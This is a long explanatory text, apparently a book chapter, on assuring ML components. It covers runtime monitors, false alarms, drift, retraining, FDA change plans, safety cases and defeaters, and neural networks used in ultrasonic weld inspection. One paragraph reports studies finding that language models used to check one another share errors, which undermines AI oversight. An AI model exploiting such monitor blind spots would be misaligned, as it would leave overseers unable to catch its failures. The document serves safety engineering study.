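| Position and angle | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal numbers | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All of them | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they removed about half of the errors. But they also rejected 41% of all the images. Rejecting that many at random would have removed about 41% of the errors, so most of the benefit came from using the network less. Reporting only the errors removed could therefore make a nearly useless monitor look good. The researchers consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use, though these monitors were deliberately simple and better ones surely exist.

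### Shared blind spots

The same researchers also damaged the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The monitor that checks image properties rejected every image, but the monitor that checks the network's internal numbers caught only about 6% of the errors, compared with 20% on undamaged images. Dario and colleagues explain that this second kind of monitor is tied to the network, so whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor.

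A monitor can fail in the same conditions as the component it checks, even if it does not use the network's internal state. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component, so a dirty lens would affect both. Using a different kind of sensor for the monitor, such as lidar alongside the component's camera, removes that cause, but heavy snow could still affect both sensors.

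A second network used as a monitor can make the same mistakes as the network it checks, even if the two were built separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many language models on multiple-choice questions. In an extreme case, two models from different companies chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment that had cast doubt on N-version programming, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Many of them failed together, as the human-written programs had.

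Voting among sensors is also less reliable when the sensors fail in the same situations. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If half of each sensor's errors came from situations that make all five fail, the majority would be wrong at least 5% of the time instead of 0.9%.

### False alarms

When failures are rare, a monitor can catch most of them and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 uses, and its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of good uses. In 100,000 uses, the monitor will on average catch 95 of 100 failures and raise 999 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms will be false. A person who has to respond to them may soon stop taking them seriously.

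False alarms can also hurt people directly. If the fallback is hard braking, and 1 in 200 needless stops ends in a collision, the 999 false alarms will cause about 5 collisions, which matches the number of failures the monitor misses. Designers would do better to use a gentler fallback, such as slowing down, for doubtful cases and keep hard braking for a measured obstacle.

The false-alarm rate in service may also be much higher than the designers intended. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by neural networks, and one set for 5% false alarms gave 26.5%. Alarms can also come too late. In one test, a monitor's timing was no better than that of random alarms, which would have missed the last useful moment in about 73% of preventable failures. An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden this problem, because the monitor predicted well which attempts would fail.

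### Drift and late labels

Conditions change in service, however well the monitor and network were tested. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that monitoring has to cover both single odd inputs and shifts across many inputs. If a camera slowly dims, each picture may look normal even though the average brightness over a month is clearly lower than it was a year earlier.

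Engineers can track averages like this without knowing the right answers. A change in the averages is a warning sign but a poor measure of harm, because some shifts do not affect a network's accuracy. Other changes do harm without altering what each input looks like. For example, the pneumonia network missed more cases in winter only because more patients were ill.

Measuring errors requires labels, which may arrive late or never. A hospital that uses a network to find tumours may wait weeks for a biopsy. If it takes biopsies only from patients whom the network flagged, it will learn about false alarms but not about missed tumours, at least until the patients who have them fall ill. To find the misses sooner, a specialist has to check a random sample of the scans that the network cleared.

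A monitor that keeps adjusting itself can follow some of these changes, but it may also learn to ignore failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested such a monitor on simulated robots. The monitor's false alarm rate was 8 to 9% in most tests, but rose to between 19 and 37% when conditions changed in several ways at once. It adjusted its alarm threshold only after successful attempts, and in one set of tests it flagged 94% of failures under this rule. When it adjusted the threshold after every attempt instead, it gave almost no false alarms but flagged only 29% of failures.

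### How often to reassess

The interval between reassessments depends on how fast performance could plausibly get worse and how long it would take to notice. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a network that missed 5% of tumours when they first assessed it, and they will tolerate a miss rate of at most 15%. They check it on batches of 200 confirmed tumours and investigate if it misses 15 or more. If the true miss rate has risen to 10%, a batch has about a 90% chance of triggering an investigation. If the rate is still 5%, the chance is about 8%.

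Call the tolerable rate *L*, the reliably detectable rate *A*, the fastest credible drift *r*, and the delay between an average scan in the batch and the decision to stop using the network *D*. In the worst case, the miss rate reaches *A* just after a check. It then keeps rising until the next check, and through the delay after that. The interval *T* therefore has to satisfy

*T* ≤ (*L* − *A*)/*r* − *D*

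If the miss rate could rise by 1 percentage point a month, it would take 5 months to go from 10% to 15%. Biopsies and analysis take 3 months, so the hospitals should check every 2 months. If the miss rate could rise by 2 points a month, the formula gives −0.5 months, so no interval is short enough. The hospitals would need faster labels, perhaps from a second reader within a week, or larger batches that could reveal a smaller rise.

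This resembles the inspection interval in damage tolerance, but engineers can measure how fast a crack grows in a given steel, whereas *r* is a judgement based on past changes at similar hospitals. The formula also covers only gradual change. A new scanner or a software update can change the miss rate suddenly, so the hospital should reassess the network before using either on patients.

### What survives retraining

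The usual response to drift is to retrain the network on newer data. Retraining changes the weights, often all of them, and much of the old evidence then describes a network no longer in use.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Operating domain, operational profile and list of hazards | Keep, if the use and conditions are the same |
| Tests and proofs of a lidar check or a fallback | Keep, if neither depends on the network |
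| Labelled test pictures | Keep only those that played no part in training or choosing the new version |
| Failure rate, degradation curves and robustness proofs | Redo |
| Alarm thresholds based on the network's confidence or internal numbers | Redo |
| Share of failures that the monitor misses | Redo |

A retrained network needs retesting even if its average accuracy improves. If the old stop-sign network made 20 errors on 10,000 signs and the new one makes 15, all 15 could be on signs that the old one read correctly. Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers to run regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. They also suggest releasing updates to a few vehicles first, because the full effects of retraining may be hard to predict.

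The assessment in the last row of the table is the most important one to repeat. Terrosi and colleagues simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a lidar monitor that could brake. They saved the network at several stages of its training, recorded its crashes at each stage, and replayed them with the monitor switched on. They found that training the network further could make the monitor less effective, and that the car as a whole could become less safe even when the network alone had become safer.

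Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old driver gets into 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres and the monitor can handle 90 of them, leaving 10 crashes. After more training, the driver gets into only 30, but the monitor can handle only 15 of those. The car now has 15 crashes, even though the driver on its own is more than three times safer. The training removed mostly the easy cases, which the monitor was already catching.

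### Approving changes in advance

Requiring a full new review after every retraining would discourage manufacturers from fixing known problems. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the period after deployment is still vague. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more definite scheme for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

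Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, a manufacturer's plan for changing a device should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the tumour network, the description might cover retraining on images from new makes of scanner. The protocol would specify where the new images come from, how the manufacturer keeps test images separate from training images, what score the new version must reach, and how hospitals receive the update. If a version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change from adult patients to children would normally need a new application, because it changes what the device is for.

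The scheme works because the manufacturer sets the pass mark before seeing the results. However, it can only cover changes that somebody foresaw, and its protection depends on what the protocol tests. If the protocol for the tumour network required only a good average score, it could approve a version that does worse on one make of scanner or makes errors that the hospital's other checks miss. The protocol should therefore include a separate score for each make of scanner and a new estimate of the monitor's miss rate.

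Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asks how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to a legal briefing, Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), these devices can change through their prompts and information sources as well as their underlying models. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable only if the monitoring finds errors quickly, and the FDA acknowledges that some users may not recognise a wrong answer. A manufacturer that relied on complaints would then have a long delay *D* and might have no safe interval.

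## Building the safety case for a learned component

The developers of the stop-sign network now have a fog limit, a count of errors on signs from real roads, and a monitor. A regulator will want to know whether the car is safe enough to use. In a safety case, the developers answer that question by arguing from their results, and they list the assumptions they had to make.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

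A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car stops at stop signs". Evidence is a fact that supports the claim, such as a test result, and the argument is the reason the evidence is enough. "The car is acceptably safe" is too vague for any single test to support, so the writer divides it into narrower claims until there is direct evidence for each one.

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, a claim is called a goal and a piece of evidence is called a solution. A strategy explains how a goal divides into smaller goals. Other symbols mark the context in which a goal applies, and the assumptions and justifications behind it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the full definitions.

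The other common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard. The templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for the firm use only five kinds of step. The writer can divide a claim into parts, make it more precise, replace it with a claim about something equivalent, calculate or prove it, or support it directly with evidence. Each step also needs a side claim explaining why it is valid. For example, developers who replace "the network misses few stop signs on the road" with "the network misses few stop signs in the test sample" need the side claim that the sample represents the road. Without it, a reader might not notice the assumption.

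The designer of a pressure vessel rarely has to make this kind of argument. Under Division 1 of the ASME code, the designer shows that the wall is thick enough given the factor of 3.5, but doesn't have to justify the factor itself. A committee chose it for all designers, so following the rule largely replaces the argument. According to Kelly (2003), such rules were once the norm in Europe, but regulators have since made developers and operators responsible for arguing that their systems are acceptably safe.

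A safety rule is easier to apply and check than a safety argument, but nobody has the failure records needed to write rules for neural networks, so their developers have to make the argument themselves.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method for writing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. For each of the method's six stages, the paper provides a GSN diagram with blanks for the developers to fill in. Its main example is also a network that detects stop signs.

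In the first stage, scoping, the developers describe the car and its surroundings and work out what the component must do for the whole car to be safe. They must show that these requirements follow from the car's hazards, whatever technology they later choose. In the example, they derive three requirements from how many signs a careful human driver misses and the car's stopping distance. The component must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

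The 95% figure needs careful wording. At 50 km/h, a camera that takes 10 frames a second records a sign about 58 times over those 80 metres, so a few scattered misses do little harm. But if testers pool the frames from all signs, a network that misses one sign in 20 in every frame can also score 95%. Burton's possible requirements for a network include a limit on successive errors, which would rule out such a network.

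The second stage turns the requirements into scores that developers can measure. Developers must show that a network with those scores will meet the original requirements. In the example, the network needs an average precision of at least 0.90, even in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when something hides up to half of the sign. This threshold would be hard to justify, because a network that never raised a false alarm but missed the sign in 10% of frames could score 0.90, although the first stage allowed it to miss only 5%.

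For the data stage, developers must show that their pictures are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between kinds of sign, and complete enough to cover the conditions they have listed. The pictures in the example come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove pictures of signs that British roads don't have. They also find too few pictures of heavy rain and add artificial ones.

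In the learning stage, the developers log their reasons for choosing the type of network and the training method, and they show that the trained network meets the requirements on an internal test set. If several candidates pass, they choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

For verification, testers must show that the network still meets its requirements on pictures the developers have not seen. They include hard but realistic cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light, and add formal proofs where they can. Because hard cases are more common in these pictures than on the road, the error rate in this test is not an estimate of the rate in use. Testers need a separate random sample to bound that rate.

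In the last stage, deployment, developers must show that the network still works on the car's own computer, which may store the weights less precisely, and that someone will notice if an assumption stops being true. Monitoring can also reveal that the original list of hazards was incomplete. After a network for diagnosing prostate cancer was deployed, its developers learned that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue as cancerous. They had not listed that hazard, so they had to reconsider their work from the first stage.

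Hawkins and other researchers have applied AMLAS to systems that recommend treatment for sepsis, brake for pedestrians and detect wildfires. These projects are evidence that engineers can follow the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues do not specify how developers should choose exact scores or justify their data requirements. They designed the method mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, not for language models.

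### A short safety case

Suppose the claim is that the network misses at most 1% of the stop signs in its operating domain. The table uses the earlier fog results and an invented random sample.

| Part of the case | What it adds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limit: the car relies on the network only when its sensor reads a visibility of at least 250 m | Defines where the claim applies | The sensor reads no more than 25% too high |
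| Test bound: 2 misses on 1,000 random signs | At most 6 misses per 1,000, with 95% confidence | The signs represent the car's roads, the tests are independent and the labels are right |
| Measured margin: at most 9 misses per 1,000 at a true visibility of 200 m | The claim also holds in the thickest fog allowed | Artificial fog is at least as hard as real fog, and nothing else makes it worse |
| Monitor: the car slows down where the map shows a sign that the network has not reported | Limits the harm from misses | The map is up to date and the car slows in time |

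The test bound is an average over the conditions in the sample. If the developers collected their signs in a dry summer, the sample would contain almost no fog. The measured margin covers that gap, because the network misses fewer than 1% of signs even in the worst fog the car should meet while relying on it. The developers no longer need to know how often fog occurs, but they must assume that their artificial fog is hard enough.

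The monitor supports the broader claim about the car but not the claim about the network, because it can't change how many signs the network misses. If tests show with 95% confidence that the map check deals with at least 95% of the misses, the developers can state with 90% confidence that no more than 5 signs in 10,000 get past both the network and the check. The confidence is lower for the combined figure because either bound could be wrong.

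Burton describes a case like this as a contract in which the output must satisfy the guarantees whenever the input satisfies the assumptions. If the developers can't support an assumption, they can narrow the contract, for example by excluding roads with out-of-date maps. Burton expects that many applications will have no convincing safety case without such restrictions.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might not hold. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in another city in which the network missed 3% of signs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as finding that all 1,000 test signs came from one street. The network may still miss fewer than 1% of signs, but the developers can no longer use that test to show it.

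Developers can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the design or the claim, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. They can find defeaters by writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops at which defence staff and outside experts looked for weaknesses in their templates.

Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby made defeaters a central part of a method called Assurance 2.0. They want each step in an argument to guarantee that the upper claim is true if the lower claims and the side claim are true. Any remaining doubt then lies in the evidence and the assumptions, where reviewers can look for it. In a report on how AI assurance might go wrong, SRI, the American research institute where Rushby worked, recommends dealing explicitly with confidence and with bias in people's judgement.

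Engineers have no agreed way to quantify the remaining doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic and expect people will often simply judge whether a defeater still matters. That could be a serious mistake, because even a small doubt can outweigh all the test evidence.

### When an assumption may be wrong

Suppose 30,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but an assessor sees a 5% chance that one of the assumptions behind them is wrong. In that case the tests are no guide, and for all the assessor knows, the network might fail every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, combine the two possibilities. If the assessor believes with probability 1 − *x* that the failure rate is at most *y*, and knows nothing about the other case, the chance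 of failure on the next use is at most

(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0501, or about 5%. Ten times as many tests would lower it only to 0.05001. To claim a rate of 1 in 1,000, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

The margin that engineers sometimes add to cover such doubt can be too small. If they are 99% confident in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula shows that they can't safely claim even 1 in 1,000, because the 1% doubt alone allows a rate of 1 in 100.

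The bound is very pessimistic, since few networks would fail every time, but an assessor who wants a lower figure needs to justify it. The most direct way is to check the doubtful assumption. If the doubt is about the labels, a second team can relabel a random sample of the signs. If this reduces the doubt from 5% to 0.5%, the bound falls to about 0.5%.

Another legitimate reason is a limit on the failure rate when the assumption about the network is wrong. Suppose a lidar check keeps dangerous failures to 1 in 100 in that case. The bound is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. This works only if the lidar check does not depend on the same assumption.

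Successful use also helps, because a single success rules out a network that always fails. The 5% bound, calculated by the method of Bishop and colleagues, falls to about 3 in 10,000 after 100 failure-free uses and to about 1.2 in 10,000 after 1,000. These figures hold only if the uses represent real operation and someone recognises every failure. If the doubt is whether the test signs represent those on the road, testing 1,000 more signs could reduce it only if they come from the road rather than the same collection.

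Bishop and colleagues also let an assessor take into account the chance that a program has no faults. That is reasonable for a simple, formally verified program, but not for a neural network known to make mistakes.

Sometimes the best solution is to require less of the component. In the early 1990s, the designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, needed its protection software to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree on whether the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system without software could support a stronger reliability claim. Regulators accepted the new figure, and later tests supported it.

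### The case against safety cases

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which the official Nimrod Review of 2009 called "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, who wrote the review, later summarised what had gone wrong. The aircraft's original manufacturers had written the safety case. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. The safety case did not properly address 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not mention that the area around the hot pipe had no fire suppression system.

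Haddon-Cave found similar problems in military safety cases generally. Consultants produced long documents, often to justify their bills, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was right. Writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. Haddon-Cave had also seen GSN diagrams yards long, and warned that complexity gives false comfort. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints.

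Nancy Leveson thinks the safety case is a flawed method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find such an argument, whether or not the system is safe. Someone who sets out to prove safety will notice the evidence for it and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would rely instead on hazard analysis, which looks for ways the system could become unsafe.

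Leveson (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, argued that reviewers have the same bias as writers, and that regulators can't be experts in every kind of argument a company might submit. One European regulator told Leveson that their industry's systems had become too complex for regulators to understand, so they relied on the companies' probability calculations. Leveson asked how regulators could tell whether the results were even reasonable, and got no answer. This objection is stronger for neural networks, because even the developers can't fully explain how a large network reaches its answers.

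Cost was another objection. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as offshore rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. Leveson also pointed out that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, uses prescriptive rules, and that advocates of safety cases had not shown that safety cases work better.

### Evidence on whether safety cases work

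Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable when used properly and did not want to abolish them. The Nimrod Review recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving operators and maintainers a major role.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, former British offshore regulator Peter Wilkinson replied that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they too imply that following them ensures safety. He recommends having a well-qualified regulator challenge the argument to counter confirmation bias. He also found no support for the claim in Leveson's 2011 paper that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

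Wilkinson cites a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety-case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The study reviewed perceived benefits, so it is weak evidence about accidents.

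Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, told Leveson that a properly done safety case should be at least as good as prescriptive rules, but that perhaps only the rail industry consistently met that condition. If a car is very safe below 40 miles per hour but everyone drives it at 50, Rae wrote, at some point people have to stop calling it a safe car. Rae suggested experiments to test whether an explicit argument helps reviewers find weaknesses, and whether they miss more if someone first leads them to expect a safe system.

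In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, even though Habli and Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS. The main review of effectiveness relied on published work and interviews, and they consider most reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases and few would pay to assure the same system twice. They add that a useless safety case does harm, since it probably takes money from other safety work. They want researchers to test rival theories of how safety cases affect what engineers do, including theories in which the effect is bad.

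Defeaters partly answer Leveson's criticism, because writers must record reasons against their own claim. Writers can still pick defeaters that are easy to answer, so it seems better for outsiders to propose them. Neural network developers have more reason to try this than pressure vessel designers, who can use a long-tested design code instead.

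## A worked case: neural networks that read ultrasonic scans of welds

Some pressure equipment owners who follow a long-tested code now use a neural network for part of the inspection work. ASME's code requires nuclear plants to inspect important welds during service, often with ultrasound. Under the damage tolerance approach, engineers set the time between inspections based on the smallest crack that an inspection can reliably find. If a network reads the scans and engineers misjudge which cracks it can find, they will set the wrong interval.

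### How a scan shows a crack

The probe sends sound into the pipe wall at an angle, often 45 degrees, and the delay before an echo returns gives the distance to whatever reflected it. A program combines the echoes into a B-scan, an image of a slice through the wall. A crack that starts at the inner surface typically gives a strong echo from its base and a weak one from its tip. The distance between these echoes shows how deep the crack is.

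A dissimilar-metal weld joins parts made of different metals, such as a carbon-steel nozzle and a stainless-steel pipe, often with a nickel alloy between them. These welds are hard to inspect because their coarse grains scatter and bend the sound. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Evaluation of Commercial Advanced NDE* (2025), which compares ultrasonic methods, found that detection rates fell as the structure of the metal became more complex. Cracks on the far side of the weld from the probe are also harder to detect, because the sound has to cross the weld metal in both directions.

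### The crack size an inspection can reliably find

Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so a detection rate means little without a size. To measure the probability of detection, testers inspect many specimens with cracks of known depth, record each crack as a hit or a miss, and fit an S-shaped curve. One common form is

POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + (*a*₅₀/*a*)ᵏ)

Here *a* is the depth of the crack, *a*₅₀ is the depth at which inspectors find a crack half the time, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows an invented inspection with *a*₅₀ = 1.2 mm and *k* = 3.17, and the lower bounds are also invented.

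| Crack depth | Best estimate of detection | Lower 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mm | 10% | 4% |
| 1.2 mm | 50% | 38% |
| 2.4 mm | 90% | 82% |
| 3.0 mm | 95% | 90% |
| 6.0 mm | 99% | 97% |

Engineers usually plan around the crack depth at which the lower bound reaches 90%, written *a*₉₀/₉₅, which is 3 mm in this example. The inspection probably finds 90% of cracks at 2.4 mm, but the testers had too few specimens to be confident. Testing more specimens could bring the 3 mm figure down towards 2.4 mm without any improvement in the inspection. Lindgren (2024) argues in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* that engineering decisions need statistical bounds of this kind before anyone relies on a network's reading.

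The curve leaves out false calls, which are reports of a flaw where there is none. A network that flagged every scan would have a perfect curve, even though it would be useless for telling flawed welds from sound ones.

### Tests for the US nuclear regulator

In June 2025 Elen and colleagues presented tests that Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge national laboratories had carried out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At Pacific Northwest, the researchers tested a commercial network made by the Finnish company Trueflaw on mock-ups of dissimilar-metal welds. Most were pipe-to-nozzle joints 12 to 14 inches across, and one was 36 inches across. Two had weld overlays, extra layers of metal that reinforce a joint. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks, grown by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal, and a few were notches cut with electric sparks.

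The conditions favoured the network. The researchers scanned each weld from both sides, using the procedure that had produced the network's training data, and left out cast stainless steel because no procedure applied to it. An inspector certified at the highest level then checked every mark the network made against the known flaws. If the network marked one crack three times, the inspector counted one hit and rejected the other two marks.

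The network found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 hits out of 40. Its precision, the share of its calls that were right, was 0.44, which implies about 47 false calls. The slides also give a "false call probability" of 44%, but a precision of 0.44 means that 56% of the calls were false. The 44% must either measure something else or be an error.

Forty flaws are too few for a strong claim. The researchers put the 95% bounds on the detection rate at 81.5% and 99.2%. To show 90% detection with 95% confidence, they would have needed 76 flaws with three misses, or 29 with no misses. The result also pools flaws of different sizes, so nobody can use it to set an inspection interval. Elen and colleagues list probability of detection among their next steps.

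A newer version of the network found every flaw but made more false calls, according to Elen in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. If it found all 40 flaws, its detection rate for flaws like these is at least 93%, with 95% confidence. But a network that marks more places will hit more flaws by chance. The network's location data were too limited for the researchers to exclude chance hits by setting a strict limit on how far a mark could be from a flaw.

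### From saw cuts to fatigue cracks

Cracks from real plants are scarce, and saw cuts are much easier to make than fatigue cracks. Developers would therefore like to train networks on saw cuts, provided the networks can then recognise cracks. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, trained a network on a stainless-steel plate with four saw cuts and tested it on three other stainless-steel specimens.

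| Test specimen | Flaws | Flaw images detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second plate | 4 saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
| Whole pipe | 3 fatigue cracks, 4 saw cuts | 89% | 14% |
| Pipe section | 3 fatigue cracks | 31% | 8% |

In the whole pipe, the network detected between 83% and 100% of the images of each fatigue crack, so a network can learn something about cracks from saw cuts. In the pipe section, it detected only 16%, 54% and 49% of the images of the three cracks. Those cracks were on the far side of the weld from the probe, which probably weakened their echoes. The researchers also suggested that the cracks were too small, but the network did worst on the largest one, which ran through about two-thirds of the wall. Each flaw appears in many neighbouring images, so these percentages are not probabilities of detecting a flaw. An analyst who investigated every flagged image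 would have found all three cracks.

The researchers then trained the network on both plates. It detected 95% of the crack images in the pipe section, but it also flagged half of the clean ones. The second plate had doubled the data but added little variety, because its saw cuts were much like the first plate's.

Training on fatigue cracks worked worse. After training on the three cracks in the pipe section, the network flagged nearly every image of the second plate, clean or not, and nothing in the whole pipe. After training on the three cracks in the whole pipe, it detected 92% of the saw-cut images from that pipe, but only 2% and 20% of those from the two plates and none of the crack images from the pipe section. Testing it only on the pipe that supplied its training data would have made it look excellent. Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli (2024), in *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images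 from Welding Defects*, also found that training on saw cuts carried over to cracks better than the reverse. With so few specimens, though, the cause could be these particular cracks rather than fatigue cracks in general.

Changes that might seem routine also stopped the network from working. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer trained it on scans from a probe that uses shear waves, which shake the metal sideways. When they tested it on scans from a probe that uses longitudinal waves, which squeeze and stretch the metal along the direction of travel, it detected no flaws in the three new specimens. When they skipped the usual cropping of the images, it detected none in the second plate or the pipe section.

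Better methods can avoid some of these failures. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model on about 500 samples from one specimen at a time and tested them on three others. They report good results on the new specimens after choosing carefully how to prepare the data and train the models. At Oak Ridge, the choice of method changed the balance between misses and false calls. One network trained on the first plate missed 8 of 270 flaw images from the whole pipe and flagged no clean ones. Another, designed to pick out anything unusual, missed 1 of 269 but flagged 183 of 327 clean images.

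### Qualification in Europe

Many European nuclear operators qualify difficult inspections using a method from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). An independent qualification body assesses the inspection against a list of defects that it must find. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (Recommended Practice 13, 2021) adapts the method for neural networks.

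The first part is a technical justification, a document that collects all the evidence that the inspection works. For an ordinary inspection, much of this evidence is physical reasoning. If engineers can explain why one crack gives the weakest echo, finding that crack in a trial is good evidence that inspectors can find the easier ones. Nobody can reason about a network's criteria in this way, so ENIQ expects the network's developers to rely more on experiments. They must describe the algorithm and the data, and keep separate sets of data for training the network, monitoring the training and judging the final version. They must also freeze the network, so that it stops learning, before the qualification body assesses it.

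The second part is a practical trial on specimens with known flaws. Qualification bodies usually test a procedure in an open trial, where the inspection team knows about the flaws, and test the inspectors in a blind trial. For a network, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial for both purposes, so that the developers can't tune the network to the specimens. The trial should include the flaws that give the poorest signals and may also include flaw types that were rare in the training data.

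ENIQ also suggests testing the network on flaws smaller than the inspection has to find, to show its "performance margin". This is closer to a structural design margin than anything available for the stop-sign network, because the flaw size required and the flaw size achieved are both in millimetres. If the owner needs to find 3 mm cracks and the network reliably finds 2 mm ones, the margin is 1.5. But that margin holds only for the welds, probes and kinds of flaw in the evidence, and the pipe section shows how quickly it could disappear elsewhere.

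ENIQ recommends monitoring the false-call rate after qualification for early signs of trouble. Clean metal is far more common than cracked metal, so a network given unfamiliar data should make extra false calls long before anyone notices a miss. This is a sensible check, but relying on it alone would have misled an owner in some of the laboratory tests. The saw-cut network did badly on the pipe section and well on the whole pipe, yet it flagged only 8% of clean images in the pipe section and 14% in the whole pipe.

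ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the fifth issue of its general method, adds Recommended Practice 13 to the list of supporting documents. Three of its rules matter particularly for networks:

- Trials can rarely include enough defects for a statistical proof, so the technical justification must explain why the results apply to other defects.
- The operator must submit every technical change to the qualification body, which would include retraining.
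- If nobody can specify the types and positions of the defects, no qualification is possible.

The last rule excludes any claim about an unknown operating domain. The first rule is harder to satisfy for a network than for an ordinary procedure, because there is little of the physical reasoning normally used to extend the results of a small trial to other defects. More specimens would help, but realistic ones are expensive and slow to make.

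Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and offshore equipment, has published a guidance note on developing, testing, deploying and managing machine learning systems used in inspection. The note is advisory and does not replace any required qualification. Under the note, qualified people and organisations remain responsible for the results.

### Ringhals

On June 3, 2025, the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden became the first to use AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. Trueflaw and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, developed the system, and the Swedish Qualification Centre approved it. It reads scans of the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel, so its record on those tubes is not evidence about dissimilar-metal welds.

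Each lid has 60 to 80 of these tubes, and scanning them produces the equivalent of about four miles of data. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) reports that the network first had to find every flaw in a blind trial. Human analysts then took the test with the network's help, and all of them passed. In earlier field trials, the network had flagged about 3% of the data for a person to examine.

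At the plant, the analysts did not trust the network at first and checked all the data themselves. After several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and at the next outage the plant relied on it from the start. Their checks were weak evidence about misses, much weaker than the blind trial, because cracks are rare. If the scans contained no cracks, the analysts would have found no misses even from a network that could not detect any.

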